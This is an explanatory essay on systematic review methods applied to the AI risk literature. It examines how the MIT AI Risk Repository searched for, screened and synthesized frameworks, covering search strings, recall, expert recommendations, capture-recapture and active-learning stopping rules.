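# Systematic review methods for synthesizing the literature on AI risk

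## What is a systematic review, and what changes when it reviews lists of AI risks?

In a systematic review, researchers find, select and combine existing documents by rules that they state in advance and report in full. The method comes from health research, where systematic reviews began to appear in the 1970s and 1980s and now inform clinical guidelines. Since about 2020, researchers have also used it to organize the literature on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

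Much of the literature on AI risk consists of lists and classifications of what could go wrong, published by academics, companies and public bodies under names such as taxonomy, typology or framework. Here, "framework" refers to all of them. A reviewer can search for and screen frameworks much as a medical reviewer searches for and screens clinical trials. Medicine's methods for combining trial results are harder to apply, because frameworks contain categories rather than measurements.

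### Why medicine moved away from narrative reviews

Until the late 1980s most medical reviews were narrative reviews, in which an expert read a selection of studies and summarized them. Readers usually had no way to learn which studies the expert had missed or excluded. In *The medical review article* (1987), Cynthia Mulrow assessed 50 reviews from four major medical journals against eight criteria. Forty had a clearly specified purpose and 37 had clear conclusions, but only one clearly specified how its author had identified, selected and validated its information.

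Expert reviews were often wrong as well as poorly described. In *Exposing the dangers to patients of medical reviews and textbooks that ignore scientific principles* (2009), Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers recount a 1992 study of 30 years of review articles and textbook chapters on heart attacks. Elliot Antman, Thomas Chalmers and their co-workers compared the advice in them with what a reader could have known at the time by pooling the available trials, recalculating as each new trial came out. After the trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, it took 13 years for more than half the experts to recommend them. For antiplatelet drugs the delay was 10 years. Some experts kept recommending treatments that had no effect on deaths or that might do harm. The findings featured prominently in the case for the Cochrane Collaboration, a non-profit founded in 1993 to prepare systematic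 reviews of health care and keep them up to date.

The study covered one disease, and Antman's group could show that the experts were wrong by comparing them with the pooled trial results. Nobody can test narrative reviews of AI risk this way, because there are no pooled results to compare them with. The case for systematic reviews of AI risk therefore has to be more modest. Stated rules make it harder to pick documents that suit a prior view, and other people can check what the reviewers did.

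### The steps

A review begins with a question. For a medical treatment, reviewers usually specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative to it and the outcome of interest. They then write a protocol, the plan of the review, and ideally register it before they start searching. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain in *Starting a review*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that the plan comes this early because reviewers nearly always know part of the literature already, and that knowledge can influence how they frame the question and which studies they include. Publishing the protocol lets others criticize the plan while it can still be changed, and lets readers see later departures from it.

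Reviewers then search databases and other sources, such as reference lists, for every document that meets the criteria. They screen the results for relevance, first by title and abstract and then by full text. In extraction, they copy defined pieces of information from each included document into a database. Reviewers of trials also judge each study's risk of bias, for example by asking how the researchers allocated patients to treatment. To reduce errors, Cochrane expects at least two people to select studies and extract data independently, and it will not publish a review by a single person. In synthesis, the reviewers combine what they extracted, which for trials they often do by meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results.

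The last step is reporting, for which PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a widely used standard. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version, a 27-item checklist with a template for a flow diagram. Reviewers who follow it give the full search strategy for every database, state how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently, name any automation tools, and describe amendments to the protocol. The flow diagram shows how many records remained at each stage, from the first search to the final set.

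PRISMA is a standard for reporting reviews. Page and colleagues write that it is not meant to guide how reviewers work and should not be used to judge a review's quality. They designed it mainly for reviews of health interventions, although many items apply more widely. A PRISMA diagram in a review of AI risks therefore lets readers follow the documents through the process, but they still have to judge for themselves whether the search was good and the coding was sound.

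### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The main example of such a review is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risk entries from 74 documents. The researchers built the database because most earlier overviews were narrative and authors used the same term for different problems or different terms for the same problem. They sorted the entries with two taxonomies, which they developed by best-fit framework synthesis, a method that starts from an existing framework and revises it to accommodate entries that do not fit. The causal taxonomy classifies a risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). The domain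 taxonomy classifies it by type of hazard or harm, with 24 subdomains under seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The reviewed frameworks covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covered 20.

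A risk entry is one risk category or subcategory that reviewers have copied from a framework into their database. If a framework has a category called "Privacy risks" with a subcategory about models that leak sensitive information, the database gains two entries. Slattery and colleagues refer at one point to 1,725 "distinct risks", but they copied entries as the original authors presented them, so the same risk can appear many times from different frameworks.

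Some entries do not describe a risk. The team defined AI risk broadly, to cover any possible "unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. They still set aside 87 entries that did not meet this definition when they coded the database against the causal taxonomy. One was the heading "Governance - Regulation", whose authors had not explained how regulation was itself a risk.

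### Systematic review, scoping review or overview of reviews?

Health researchers distinguish several kinds of review that share most of the steps above. In *Systematic review or scoping review?*, Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018) recommend a systematic review for answering a precise question about a treatment or practice, and a scoping review for mapping a body of literature or clarifying its concepts. In *Overviews of Reviews*, Pollock, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) describe another type, for topics that already have several systematic reviews.

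| Type | What the reviewers include | What they produce | Do they appraise quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | Studies that bear on a specific question | An answer that can inform practice or policy | Yes |
| Scoping review | Documents on a broader topic | A map of the literature, its concepts and its gaps | Usually not |
| Overview of reviews | Systematic reviews only | A summary of evidence across those reviews | Yes, for each review |

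The Repository does not exactly match any row. Slattery and colleagues state that they conducted a systematic review, but the two methods guides they cite there are both about rapid reviews, which shorten some steps to save time. They registered a protocol in April 2024, before their search. They aimed to clarify terms and map what others have written, which Munn and colleagues describe as purposes of a scoping review. The Repository's methods also do not include appraising the quality of each framework. This does not make the work careless, since a scoping review also needs a protocol and often involves an exhaustive search. But Munn and colleagues warn that recommendations for practice may be very limited when reviewers have not appraised the evidence, and this warning applies to the Repository.

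The article's title also includes the term "meta-review", which Pollock and colleagues list as a synonym for an overview of reviews. The Repository is not an overview in their strict sense, because a Cochrane overview excludes narrative reviews and government reports. The Repository's 74 documents are 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 8 conference papers and 15 reports, and few of them are systematic reviews. "Meta-review" is better read loosely, as a review of documents that survey risks.

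Gough, Thomas and Oliver (2012), in *Clarifying differences between review designs and methods*, doubt that reviews can be sorted into fixed types, because the types overlap too much. They recommend describing a review by the dimensions on which reviews differ. For a review of AI risk, one of those dimensions, the logic of the synthesis, matters more than the label the review is given.

### Aggregating results and configuring concepts

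Gough and colleagues distinguish between aggregating and configuring. Reviewers who aggregate fix their concepts in advance, then combine the observations that fall under them to estimate a quantity more precisely. Reviewers who configure arrange ideas from different documents into a structure and develop their concepts as they work.

The choice between aggregating and configuring also affects earlier steps. Reviewers who aggregate need all the relevant studies, or at least an unbiased set, because a skewed selection skews the estimate. They also want studies similar enough to combine. Reviewers who configure need enough variety to reveal the patterns, so differences between documents are useful to them. Some of these reviewers judge a document's quality by its methods, as a Cochrane team would, while others give more weight to what it contributes to the synthesis.

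Reviews of AI risk mainly configure. Their data are other authors' categories, so there is no effect size to pool, and the reviewers usually do not test whether a risk is real. An aggregative review also assumes that its concepts are already "largely secure and well specified", according to *Conducting a critical interpretive synthesis of the literature on access to healthcare*. The field of AI risk lacks such concepts, which is why Slattery and colleagues undertook their review.

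Configuring is an established approach in health research. *Impact of economic recessions on healthcare workers and their crises' responses* (Jesus, Kondilis and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned systematic review, which it calls configurative, that would use best-fit framework synthesis to produce a conceptual framework. Eligible studies had to report data or original analyses concerning health workers, such as evidence on pay or migration, so the finished framework would be based on observations. The Repository required each included document to contain a structured classification of risks, but did not require that classification to be based on observations.

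Reviews of theories are a closer parallel to reviews of AI risk lists. *Considering methodological options for reviews of theory* leaves open whether reviewers can integrate theories whose vocabularies may not be comparable. The same doubt applies to combining a computer scientist's categories with a lawyer's in one scheme.

### Ten trials and ten frameworks

Suppose that ten trials test the same drug, each with 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 controls. In every trial, 10% of the controls and 8% of the treated patients die. The difference is 2 deaths per 100 patients, with a standard error of about 1.28. Each trial is inconclusive because its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 fewer deaths per 100 to 0.5 more. A standard meta-analysis weights each trial by one over the square of its standard error. With ten equal trials, the pooled difference is still 2, but the standard error falls to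 1.28 divided by the square root of ten, or about 0.40. The interval now runs from 1.2 to 2.8 fewer deaths per 100, so the combined trials support the conclusion that the drug reduces deaths.

Pooling trials works because each one observed different patients and counted the same outcome. The conclusion also remains open to correction. Cochrane's logo depicts a set of pooled trials of corticosteroids, given before premature birth to prevent newborn deaths. In 2016 Iain Chalmers described how a large trial in low- and middle-income countries had cast doubt on the pooled result. The trial tested a programme to increase use of the drugs, and the researchers estimated 3.5 extra newborn deaths for every 1,000 women exposed to it. The World Health Organization narrowed its guidance in response. In 2020 Cochrane reviewers added studies from poorer settings and found that the drugs reduced newborn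 deaths regardless of a setting's resources.

When ten frameworks each list "privacy", a reviewer first has to establish whether the word means the same thing in each. Slattery and colleagues point out that it can refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Their domain taxonomy puts leaks under privacy and security, and malicious surveillance under malicious actors and misuse. The same risk can also appear under different names. Researchers at Google DeepMind put leaks of private information under "information hazards", so a reviewer who counted only category titles containing "privacy" would miss them.

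Suppose the reviewer reads all ten definitions and finds that every one concerns leaks. The agreement shows that ten teams thought the problem deserved a heading. The synthesis would have included it even if only one framework had listed it. The other nine may improve the definition or add examples, but there is no estimate for them to make more precise. The ten judgements also may not be independent, since authors read one another and some publish several versions of a framework. Agreement among well-informed people is some evidence that a problem exists, as expert testimony generally is. But the reviewer cannot tell from the count what grounds each team had, and finding out how often language models leak personal data requires testing the models.

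Reviews of AI risks also have to interpret omissions differently. A well-run trial that finds no benefit is evidence against the drug, but a framework without a privacy category is not evidence against privacy risks, because it may have been written about something else. Slattery and colleagues found that 3% of frameworks covered AI welfare (the possible interests of AI systems themselves) and 7% covered risks from interactions between multiple AI systems. They reasonably treat these low figures as possible gaps in the literature.

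Those percentages are still a form of aggregation, and Gough and colleagues note that most reviews use both logics to some degree. A reviewer can build a sound set of categories from an incomplete collection of frameworks if the collection is varied enough. But the reviewer needs a collection that represents the whole literature to state what share of frameworks mention a risk, so the percentages depend on the search far more than the categories do. Even with a perfect search, the percentages would only measure how much attention authors give a risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record the likelihood or severity of any risk in the database.

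## How do reviewers search for AI risk documents, and what do the searches miss?

Reviewers look for AI risk documents by searching databases, following citations from documents they already have, and asking experts. Another team can repeat a database search if it has the exact query and date, so a review's claim to be systematic depends largely on that search. But the database search supplied only 21 of the 74 documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

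### How a search string works

A search string is the query that reviewers enter into a database. To write one, they divide their question into concepts and list synonyms for each. They join the synonyms for each concept with OR and the resulting groups with AND, so a record must match at least one synonym for every concept. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "taxonom*" matches "taxonomy", "taxonomies" and "taxonomic".

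Choosing search terms involves a trade-off between recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Suppose 100 relevant documents exist, and a search string retrieves 2,000 records that include 80 of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4%. The reviewers then add synonyms and retrieve 6,000 records, including 90 of the relevant documents. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 1.5%, and the reviewers must screen 4,000 more records to gain ten documents.

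Each block of search terms added with AND usually raises precision and lowers recall. If three blocks each match 90% of the relevant documents, and their misses are independent, only about 73% of those documents match all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

AI risk is difficult to search for by keyword. A medical paper about an AI framework for predicting the risk of heart disease contains "AI", "framework" and "risk", so it matches a search for frameworks of AI risk. Reviewers also have to guess the authors' vocabulary, because preprint servers have no standard subject headings for AI risk frameworks. Medical reviewers can search the database MEDLINE by subject heading, which can find articles whatever words their authors used.

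### What the MIT string leaves out

On 4 April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. Their search string has three blocks of terms and a filter for English.

| Concept | Terms in the string | Some relevant wordings outside it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | artificial intelligence, AI, artificial general intelligence, AGI | large language model, LLM, machine learning, foundation model, algorithmic system, chatbot |
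| Framework | framework, taxonom*, review | classification, typology, survey, overview, catalogue |
| Risk | risk, harm, hazard | danger, threat, safety, misuse, failure, ethical issue |

The framework block contains no form of the word "classification", even though the team was looking for structured classifications of risk. The article also names "overview" as a search term, but the printed string does not contain it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a widely cited 2023 preprint from the Center for AI Safety, entered the Repository through expert consultation. The search may have missed the preprint because it ran without "overview", or the team may have retrieved it and never reached it in screening.

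Titles suggest that the string missed some documents because they used words other than "risk", "harm" or "hazard", but titles alone can't settle this because the search also covered abstracts and keywords. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, on arXiv since 2018, has a title that matches the first two blocks of the string but uses "safety" where the third requires one of those words. The team added it only in December 2024. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also matches two blocks, but uses "dangerous" in place of the third. Slattery and colleagues' list of documents shows that they found this paper through citation searching rather than the database search, and they used it as the starting framework for their causal taxonomy, which is half of their classification scheme.

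Database searches can miss reports by companies, governments and campaign groups, because Scopus and preprint servers hold few of them. Four of the 43 documents in the first version of the Repository were reports, and reviewers found all four through citations or experts.

### Testing precision and testing recall

Reviewers can test a search string on a sample before committing to it. Risto Uuk and co-workers did this in May 2024 for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of large-scale threats to societies and economies. They compared two strings, each combining terms for AI with terms for large-scale risk. The first required two words, such as "systemic" and "risk", to appear anywhere in the searched text, while the second required them to appear together as a phrase.

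The team tried both strings in Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein, which is part of a legal database. Three reviewers independently judged the results by title. They sorted the records from newest to oldest, because each database has its own undisclosed way of ranking results by relevance. With the first string, 64 of 478 records (13.4%) were relevant, compared with 143 of 576 (24.8%) with the second. The second string did better in all three databases, and the team adopted it.

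These percentages measure precision, not recall. If the full searches had retrieved 10,000 records with the first string and 1,800 with the second, the precision found in the test would imply about 1,340 relevant records for the first and 450 for the second. The second string, though more precise, would then have missed about two-thirds of the relevant records that the first found. The test could not show this because the reviewers judged only 200 records per string in Web of Science and in Scopus.

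The second string probably had lower recall. Any text that contains the phrase "systemic risk" also contains the words "systemic" and "risk", so nearly everything that matches the second string matches the first, but a paper on "systemic and long-term risks" matches only the first. Uuk and colleagues report that the second string also produced a higher total of relevant articles, but in the two larger databases the sample sizes were equal, so this is the same finding as a higher proportion of relevant articles. In MyHein, the stricter string unexpectedly returned more records than the looser one (176 versus 78). The database may have processed the two strings differently, or the team may have used different settings.

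Judging relevance by title is also lenient. The full search with the second string found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates, and only 112 of those (8%) passed title and abstract screening. The final review includes 86. Uuk and colleagues list possible keyword omissions among their limitations. Choosing the more precise string was still reasonable, since three people each had to read every title and abstract, but the test doesn't show how many relevant documents that string missed.

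To test a search string's recall, reviewers need to count how many documents it retrieves from a relevant set they found another way. Slattery and colleagues had four key papers in mind when they screened, and their search had retrieved all four. This is weak evidence of high recall, because a string with a recall of only 50% would still retrieve all four about one time in 16. The evidence is even weaker if the team knew those papers when it chose the search terms.

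Another rough check of the MIT search uses the eight papers about large-scale harms that Uuk and colleagues consulted before writing their search strings. Five of the eight are now in the Repository and therefore met its criteria. The MIT database search found three of these, experts supplied a fourth, and the fifth, a 2023 map of risks from general-purpose AI by Maham and Küspert, was added in December 2024. Five documents are far too few for an estimate, and the two teams were connected, since Uuk is also an author of the Repository. But the check requires only two published lists, so a review team could repeat it with a larger one.

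### When the search terms define the field

A search string can also determine what a review concludes. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research to find out what kinds of risk it addresses. They were responding to a view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk from future systems. Their query combined terms for AI and machine learning with "safe*", "robust*" or "align*", plus a broad set of words for stages in a system's life. They had found 2,666 papers in Web of Science and Scopus by 1 November 2023. They added 117 through citation searching from 11 influential papers and selected 383 from the combined set.

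The reviewers sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group, "noise and outliers", covers problems such as classifiers that perform poorly when some training examples have wrong labels. Existential risk was far less prominent. The reviewers concluded that AI safety research is much broader than its public image and continues older traditions of safety engineering.

The ranking is partly a result of the search term "robust*". Statistics and machine learning papers use "robust" as the standard term for methods that tolerate noise and outliers, so searching for it retrieves many papers about noise and outliers. The query had no comparable term for existential risk, fairness, privacy or misuse. A paper on any of those subjects could be included only if its title, abstract or keywords also contained a form of "safe", "robust" or "align". The choice of databases skewed the results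 in the same direction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the databases mostly left out preprints and did not cover the online forums where some communities discuss AI safety.

The reviewers excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, a safeguard that should have removed purely statistical work on robustness. The 383 papers are still ample evidence for their main claim, that a large body of practical safety research exists. The order of the eight types is less certain, because the same method could have produced a different largest category if the query had contained "existential" and "catastrophic" and lacked "robust*".

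The published query also shows why a second person should check a search string. It includes "decomission*", which is missing an "m" and so cannot match "decommissioning". The error probably had little effect here because the term was one of many alternatives, but a misspelling in a block with few terms could remove a whole topic from a review.

### Citations and experts

Reviewers supplement database searches partly because search strings can miss relevant documents. They check the reference lists of documents they have already included (backward citation searching) and look for later documents that cite them (forward citation searching). Neither method requires guessing an author's vocabulary, so citation searching can find a paper on "dangerous" AI that a search for "risk" missed.

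Citation searching also misses some documents. Reference lists lead only to older documents, and a new framework has few citations that would lead reviewers to it. Because authors tend to cite people in their own discipline, a search that starts with no legal scholarship may never find any.

Experts can name very recent documents, as well as reports that no database indexes. The Repository's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, thanks a number of people for feedback and input, including several who wrote frameworks in the Repository. Such people know the literature well, but other experts would probably have suggested different documents.

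Slattery and colleagues report enough to work out what each route contributed.

| Route | Records or suggestions | Documents included | Share of the 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 13,171 | 21 | 28% |
| Citation searching | 4,192, together with the first experts | 13 | 18% |
| First expert consultation | (counted above) | 9 | 12% |
| Recommendations, May 2024 to March 2025 | 44 | 22 | 30% |
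| Recommendations, March to December 2025 | 78 | 9 | 12% |

The database search produced one included document for every 627 records. Citations and the first experts together produced one for every 191, and later recommendations produced one for every four. This comparison overstates the advantage of recommendations, because the people who made them had already done some of the screening. It may also understate the yield of the database search, because the team used active learning and left thousands of records unread.

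The 28% is also an unfair estimate of the search's recall, because many later additions did not exist in April 2024. Slattery and colleagues date eight of the 31 later additions to 2023 or earlier. Adding those eight to the first 43 documents gives 51, of which the database search supplied 41%. A few documents from 2024 may belong on the other side of the cut-off, but moving them would change the result by only a percentage point or two. The true recall of searching and screening combined was probably lower than 41%, because the calculation leaves out eligible documents that nobody has yet found.

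The database search missed well-known documents as well as obscure ones. Slattery and colleagues list the 20 most cited documents in the Repository, using counts from November 2025. The database search found eight of them, citation searching found five, and experts suggested seven, counting later recommendations. Citation searching and expert recommendations both favour well-known work, so they could be expected to find highly cited documents, but a database search with high recall would have left them few to add.

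### How much of the search could another team repeat?

In the first version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues wrote that they focused on "rapidly and reproducibly" identifying frameworks. They published their search string, databases and search date, which is more than many reviewers do. Another team could rerun the Scopus search and compare the results.

Repeating the other seven database searches would take some guesswork because the article gives one string for all eight sources, and that string contains Scopus commands that preprint servers do not generally recognize. Readers also cannot be sure which query the team ran because of the uncertainty about "overview". The PRISMA standard calls for the full strategy for every database so that others can repeat the searches.

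Citation searching is repeatable in principle. Reference lists do not change, so a second team that started with the same documents should find the same older ones, although the list of later citing papers grows every month. Expert advice is not repeatable, because nobody can recreate who happened to write to the team. Including the first consultation, 40 of the 74 documents (54%) came from experts or other people's recommendations.

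According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens each submission against the published criteria, and a public spreadsheet records every inclusion and exclusion. This lets critics dispute any individual decision, but not identify eligible documents that nobody submitted.

Asking experts is still useful, because without citations and recommendations the Repository would be much smaller and would lack a dozen of its 20 most cited sources. But the claim of a reproducible search is fully true of only a little more than a quarter of the collection. "A systematic search, extended by recommendation" would describe the whole more accurately.

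### Keeping a review up to date

The Repository describes itself as a living database. In health research, reviewers continually update a "living systematic review" by rerunning the searches at stated intervals, often monthly, and adding any studies that meet the criteria. Repeating the search matters because it gives every new study a similar chance of inclusion, whether or not anyone has told the reviewers about it.

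Anyone can also recommend a document for the Repository through an online form, and Slattery and colleagues describe reviewing the recommendations twice a year. The first version, with 43 documents, appeared in August 2024. The team added 13 documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). In late 2024 the team had planned quarterly updates for 2025, so even this lighter process proved hard to sustain.

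The team does not appear to have re-run its database search since 4 April 2024. Slattery and colleagues attribute all 31 later documents to recommendations, and neither update mentions a new search. In June 2026 the Repository's web page still gave a total of 74 frameworks. In August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website index still listed the December 2025 version as the latest.

A framework published after the search can therefore be added only if someone recommends it. That favours authors who know about the project or have well-connected readers. Relying on recommendations also makes trends hard to interpret. If the share of frameworks about AI agents rises from one version to the next, the literature may have changed, or different people may have filled in the form.

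The falling acceptance rate is weak evidence that the team has found most eligible frameworks. The team included 22 of the first 44 recommendations but only nine of the next 78. The rate may have fallen because few eligible frameworks remain, or because a wider public began submitting documents without reading the criteria. Running the 2024 search string again on records added since then would help to distinguish between these explanations, but it would still omit relevant terms. The team would do better to add those terms and search the earlier years again too.

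### Estimating what nobody found

Reviewers can sometimes use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals, to estimate how many documents they have missed. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them, then later catch a second sample. If 60% of the second sample is marked, the first catch probably took about 60% of the fish in the lake. For reviewers, two independent search routes can serve as the two catches.

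Suppose that a database search finds 30 eligible documents, and that experts who have not seen the results name 20, of which the search found 12. The search's estimated recall is then 12 / 20, or 60%. If 30 documents are 60% of the total, the total is 50. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by their overlap (30 × 20 / 12 = 50). The reviewers have 38 different documents (30 + 20 − 12), so they appear to be missing about 12.

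The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A common correction for small samples lowers it to 49, with a 95% interval from about 37 to 61. The reviewers already have 38 documents, so they could be missing anywhere from none to more than 20. Even a rough estimate like this helps reviewers judge whether to describe a collection as comprehensive.

The method assumes that the two routes are independent and that every document is equally easy to find. Literature searches rarely satisfy either assumption. Famous frameworks are easy to find by any route, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Citation searching is an especially poor second route because it starts from the documents that the first search found. Both routes must also use the same eligibility criteria and cut-off date.

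The Repository has not published the figures needed for the calculation. Its first report assigns each of the 43 documents to a single route, so a document that the search found and an expert also named is listed under only one of the two. The 13,171 records from databases and the 4,192 from other routes add up to 75 more than the 17,288 unique records, which suggests some overlap, but the method requires the overlap among eligible documents. Later recommendations cannot help either, because the form is for frameworks that are missing from the database. If people use the form as instructed, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

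To make it possible to estimate how many documents were missed, a review has to report how many eligible documents each route found before the team removed duplicates, and how many both routes found. A database column listing every route that found each document is more useful. The reviewers also have to ask their experts for a list before showing them the search results. This would add very little work for a team that already publishes a spreadsheet of its documents.

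## When can reviewers stop screening?

The searches for the MIT AI Risk Repository produced 17,288 unique records. The reviewers read the titles and abstracts of 7,945 and left the other 9,343 unread. They used active learning, in which a model puts the records most likely to be relevant first, so that reviewers can stop when few relevant ones remain. It is hard to know when to stop, because reviewers can't count the relevant records among those they haven't read.

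### How active learning orders the records

In active learning, reviewers label a random sample of records as relevant or irrelevant, and the software trains a classifier on those labels. The classifier scores every unread record, and a reviewer reads and labels the one with the highest score. The software then retrains the classifier and ranks the remaining records again, and this repeats until the reviewers stop. Reviewers judge each record they read, but the ranking determines which ones they exclude unread.

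Slattery and colleagues used ASReview, a free, open-source screening program. Their first model represented each record by its word frequencies, and a naive Bayes classifier treated each word as separate evidence for or against relevance. Such a model can learn that the word "taxonomy" is a sign of relevance, but it has no information that "hazard" and "danger" have similar meanings. Their second model used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A neural network classified the records from those numbers. Models of this kind need more training data, so reviewers usually start with a simpler one.

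ASReview probably ranked only the records from the database search, since one author screened the 4,192 records from citations and experts. That leaves about 13,100 records in ASReview, of which the team read about 3,800 (29%).

### The SAFE procedure and the missed key paper

To decide when to stop, the team used a set of rules of thumb that Boetje and van de Schoot (2024) describe in *The SAFE procedure*. Reviewers stop using the first model only when they have met four conditions:

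1. They have found all the key papers, which are papers they knew in advance to be relevant.
2. They have read at least twice as many records as the estimated number of relevant ones. The estimate comes from the random sample at the start.
3. They have read at least 10% of the collection.
4. The last 50 or so records were all irrelevant.

The reviewers then switch to a different model and continue until they reach another run of irrelevant records. Finally, a second person rechecks the rejected records that a model ranks as most likely relevant.

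The MIT team met three of the four conditions. It did not meet the first because the model had ranked one of the four key papers thousands of records further down. After switching to the second model, the team found the paper within two records.

None of the other three conditions was likely to reveal this problem. The second requires more reading than the third only if over 5% of the collection is relevant, and the MIT team assessed the full text of 91 documents, or 1.1% of the records it had read. The third condition requires a fixed amount of reading, whatever the reviewers find. The fourth is easy to meet when relevant records are rare. Boetje and van de Schoot present 50 as an example, not an exact rule, and did not compare their procedure with other stopping rules.

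The second model's quick success is a good reason to switch models. But four papers are as weak a test of the screening as they were of the search. If they were a random sample of the relevant documents, finding three of the four would give a 95% confidence interval for recall of 19% to 99%.

### What 50 irrelevant records in a row can prove

Suppose the last 50 records had been a random sample of the unread ones. If a share p of the unread records is relevant, the chance that all 50 are irrelevant is about (1 − p)^50. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. At 95% confidence, up to 5.8% of the unread records could therefore still be relevant, or roughly 540 of the 9,343.

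The true number is almost certainly far lower. The reviewers read the records in ranked order, so if the ranking worked at all, the last 50 they read were more likely to be relevant than those still unread. For 5.8% of the unread records to be relevant, five times the 1.1% among those they read, the model would have had to rank relevant records near the bottom.

However, the run of 50 irrelevant records adds little to this argument. If 1.1% of records are relevant, 50 records picked at random have about a 56% chance of all being irrelevant. Such runs are common in a collection like this one, however many relevant records remain. Reviewers can be confident that few remain only if the ranking is good, and the missed key paper shows that the first model's ranking could fail badly.

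Recall can also be low when only a very small share of the unread records is relevant. If 0.2% of the unread records were eligible for the Repository, there would be about 19 of them. Screening identified 21 eligible documents from the database search, so it would have found only about half of the eligible documents that the search retrieved. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) make the general point in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* that recall depends on how many relevant records are left, and that number can be large in a big unread pile even when the rate looks negligible.

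### How well do simple stopping rules perform in tests?

Researchers test stopping rules on completed reviews, where people have already labelled every record. A program replays the screening, stops when the rule's condition is met, and counts the relevant records it has missed.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen replayed screening on 21 collections, mostly from medical reviews, 100 times each. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row failed to reach 95% recall in 39% of replays. In a later commentary, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) report that the 5th percentile of recall was as low as 53%. These results are for the 50-record rule alone, so they probably understate how well the full SAFE procedure performs.

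Campos, Fütterer and colleagues (2024) tested combined stopping rules in *Screening Smarter, Not Harder*. They used ASReview to replay 27 reviews in education and educational psychology with ten models. Because the collections varied in size, the researchers defined the length of a run of irrelevant records as a percentage of the collection.

| When the reviewers stop | Mean recall | Standard deviation | Irrelevant records left unread (mean) |
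|---|---|---|---|
| After a run of 1% | 59% | 36 points | 81% |
| After a run of 5% | 92% | 19 points | 45% |
| After reading 30% | 76% | 18 points | 78% |
| After reading 30% and a run of 1% | 85% | 16 points | 69% |
| After reading 20% and a run of 5% | 95% | 13 points | 42% |

The averages hide some very poor results. With a run of 5%, for example, the median recall was 99%, but enough simulations did badly to pull the mean down to 92%. A team running a new review cannot tell whether its collection is one on which the stopping rule would do badly.

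The MIT team read about 29% of its database records, and a run of 50 was about 0.4% of the total. The closest rule in the table is the fourth, which had a mean recall of 85% but requires a longer run. The MIT team's recall may have been higher, because relevant records were much rarer in its collection. In the education reviews, an average of 19% of records went on to full-text screening. Campos and colleagues found that when fewer of a collection's records were relevant, reviewers could reach 95% recall after reading a smaller share of it.

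*To include or not to include?* (Verdonschot, Dilles and colleagues, 2026) simulated the SAFE procedure on four reviews of medication management, which are a closer match in size and rarity of relevant records. The reviews had 3,475 to 16,218 records each, of which at most 1% were included. With the best settings, reading 10–11% of the records was enough to find every included study in three of the reviews. In the largest, the same settings found only 87% of the included studies, while a simpler naive Bayes model based on word frequencies found them all.

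The opposite happened at MIT, where the simpler model missed the key paper. Neither type of model is always safer, which supports SAFE's advice to use two. The results also somewhat overstate how well the models would perform in practice, because Verdonschot and colleagues could identify the best settings only by knowing which studies belonged in each review.

Even with perfect stopping, reviewers often have to read more than the MIT team did. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* reports 223 simulated screenings of 81 collections, in which an average of 5% of records were relevant. A quarter of the simulations reached 99% recall after screening at most 32% of the records, half needed more than 49%, and a quarter needed more than 66%. Few reviewers of AI risk would insist on 99%, but these figures come from simulations in which the relevant records were already known.

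### Do these results carry over to AI risk?

Medicine has standard names for most diseases and symptoms, which helps a model that learns from words. The AI risk literature has no such shared vocabulary. Education research has a similar problem, so the education study by Campos and colleagues is probably a better guide than most medical simulations.

At 95% recall, the study's models spared reviewers from screening an average of 58% of the irrelevant records. An earlier study of reviews in medicine, psychology and software engineering, which the study uses for comparison, found a saving of 83% on a slightly different measure. The study suggests that unsettled vocabulary, complex inclusion criteria and the high share of relevant records contributed to the gap, but it can't separate their effects.

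Models that used sentence embeddings did somewhat better. The best of them spared reviewers from screening 65% of the irrelevant records, versus 57% for naive Bayes with word frequencies, the combination the MIT team started with. The difference is small compared with the variation between reviews, but it fits the idea that embeddings help when authors use different words for similar things.

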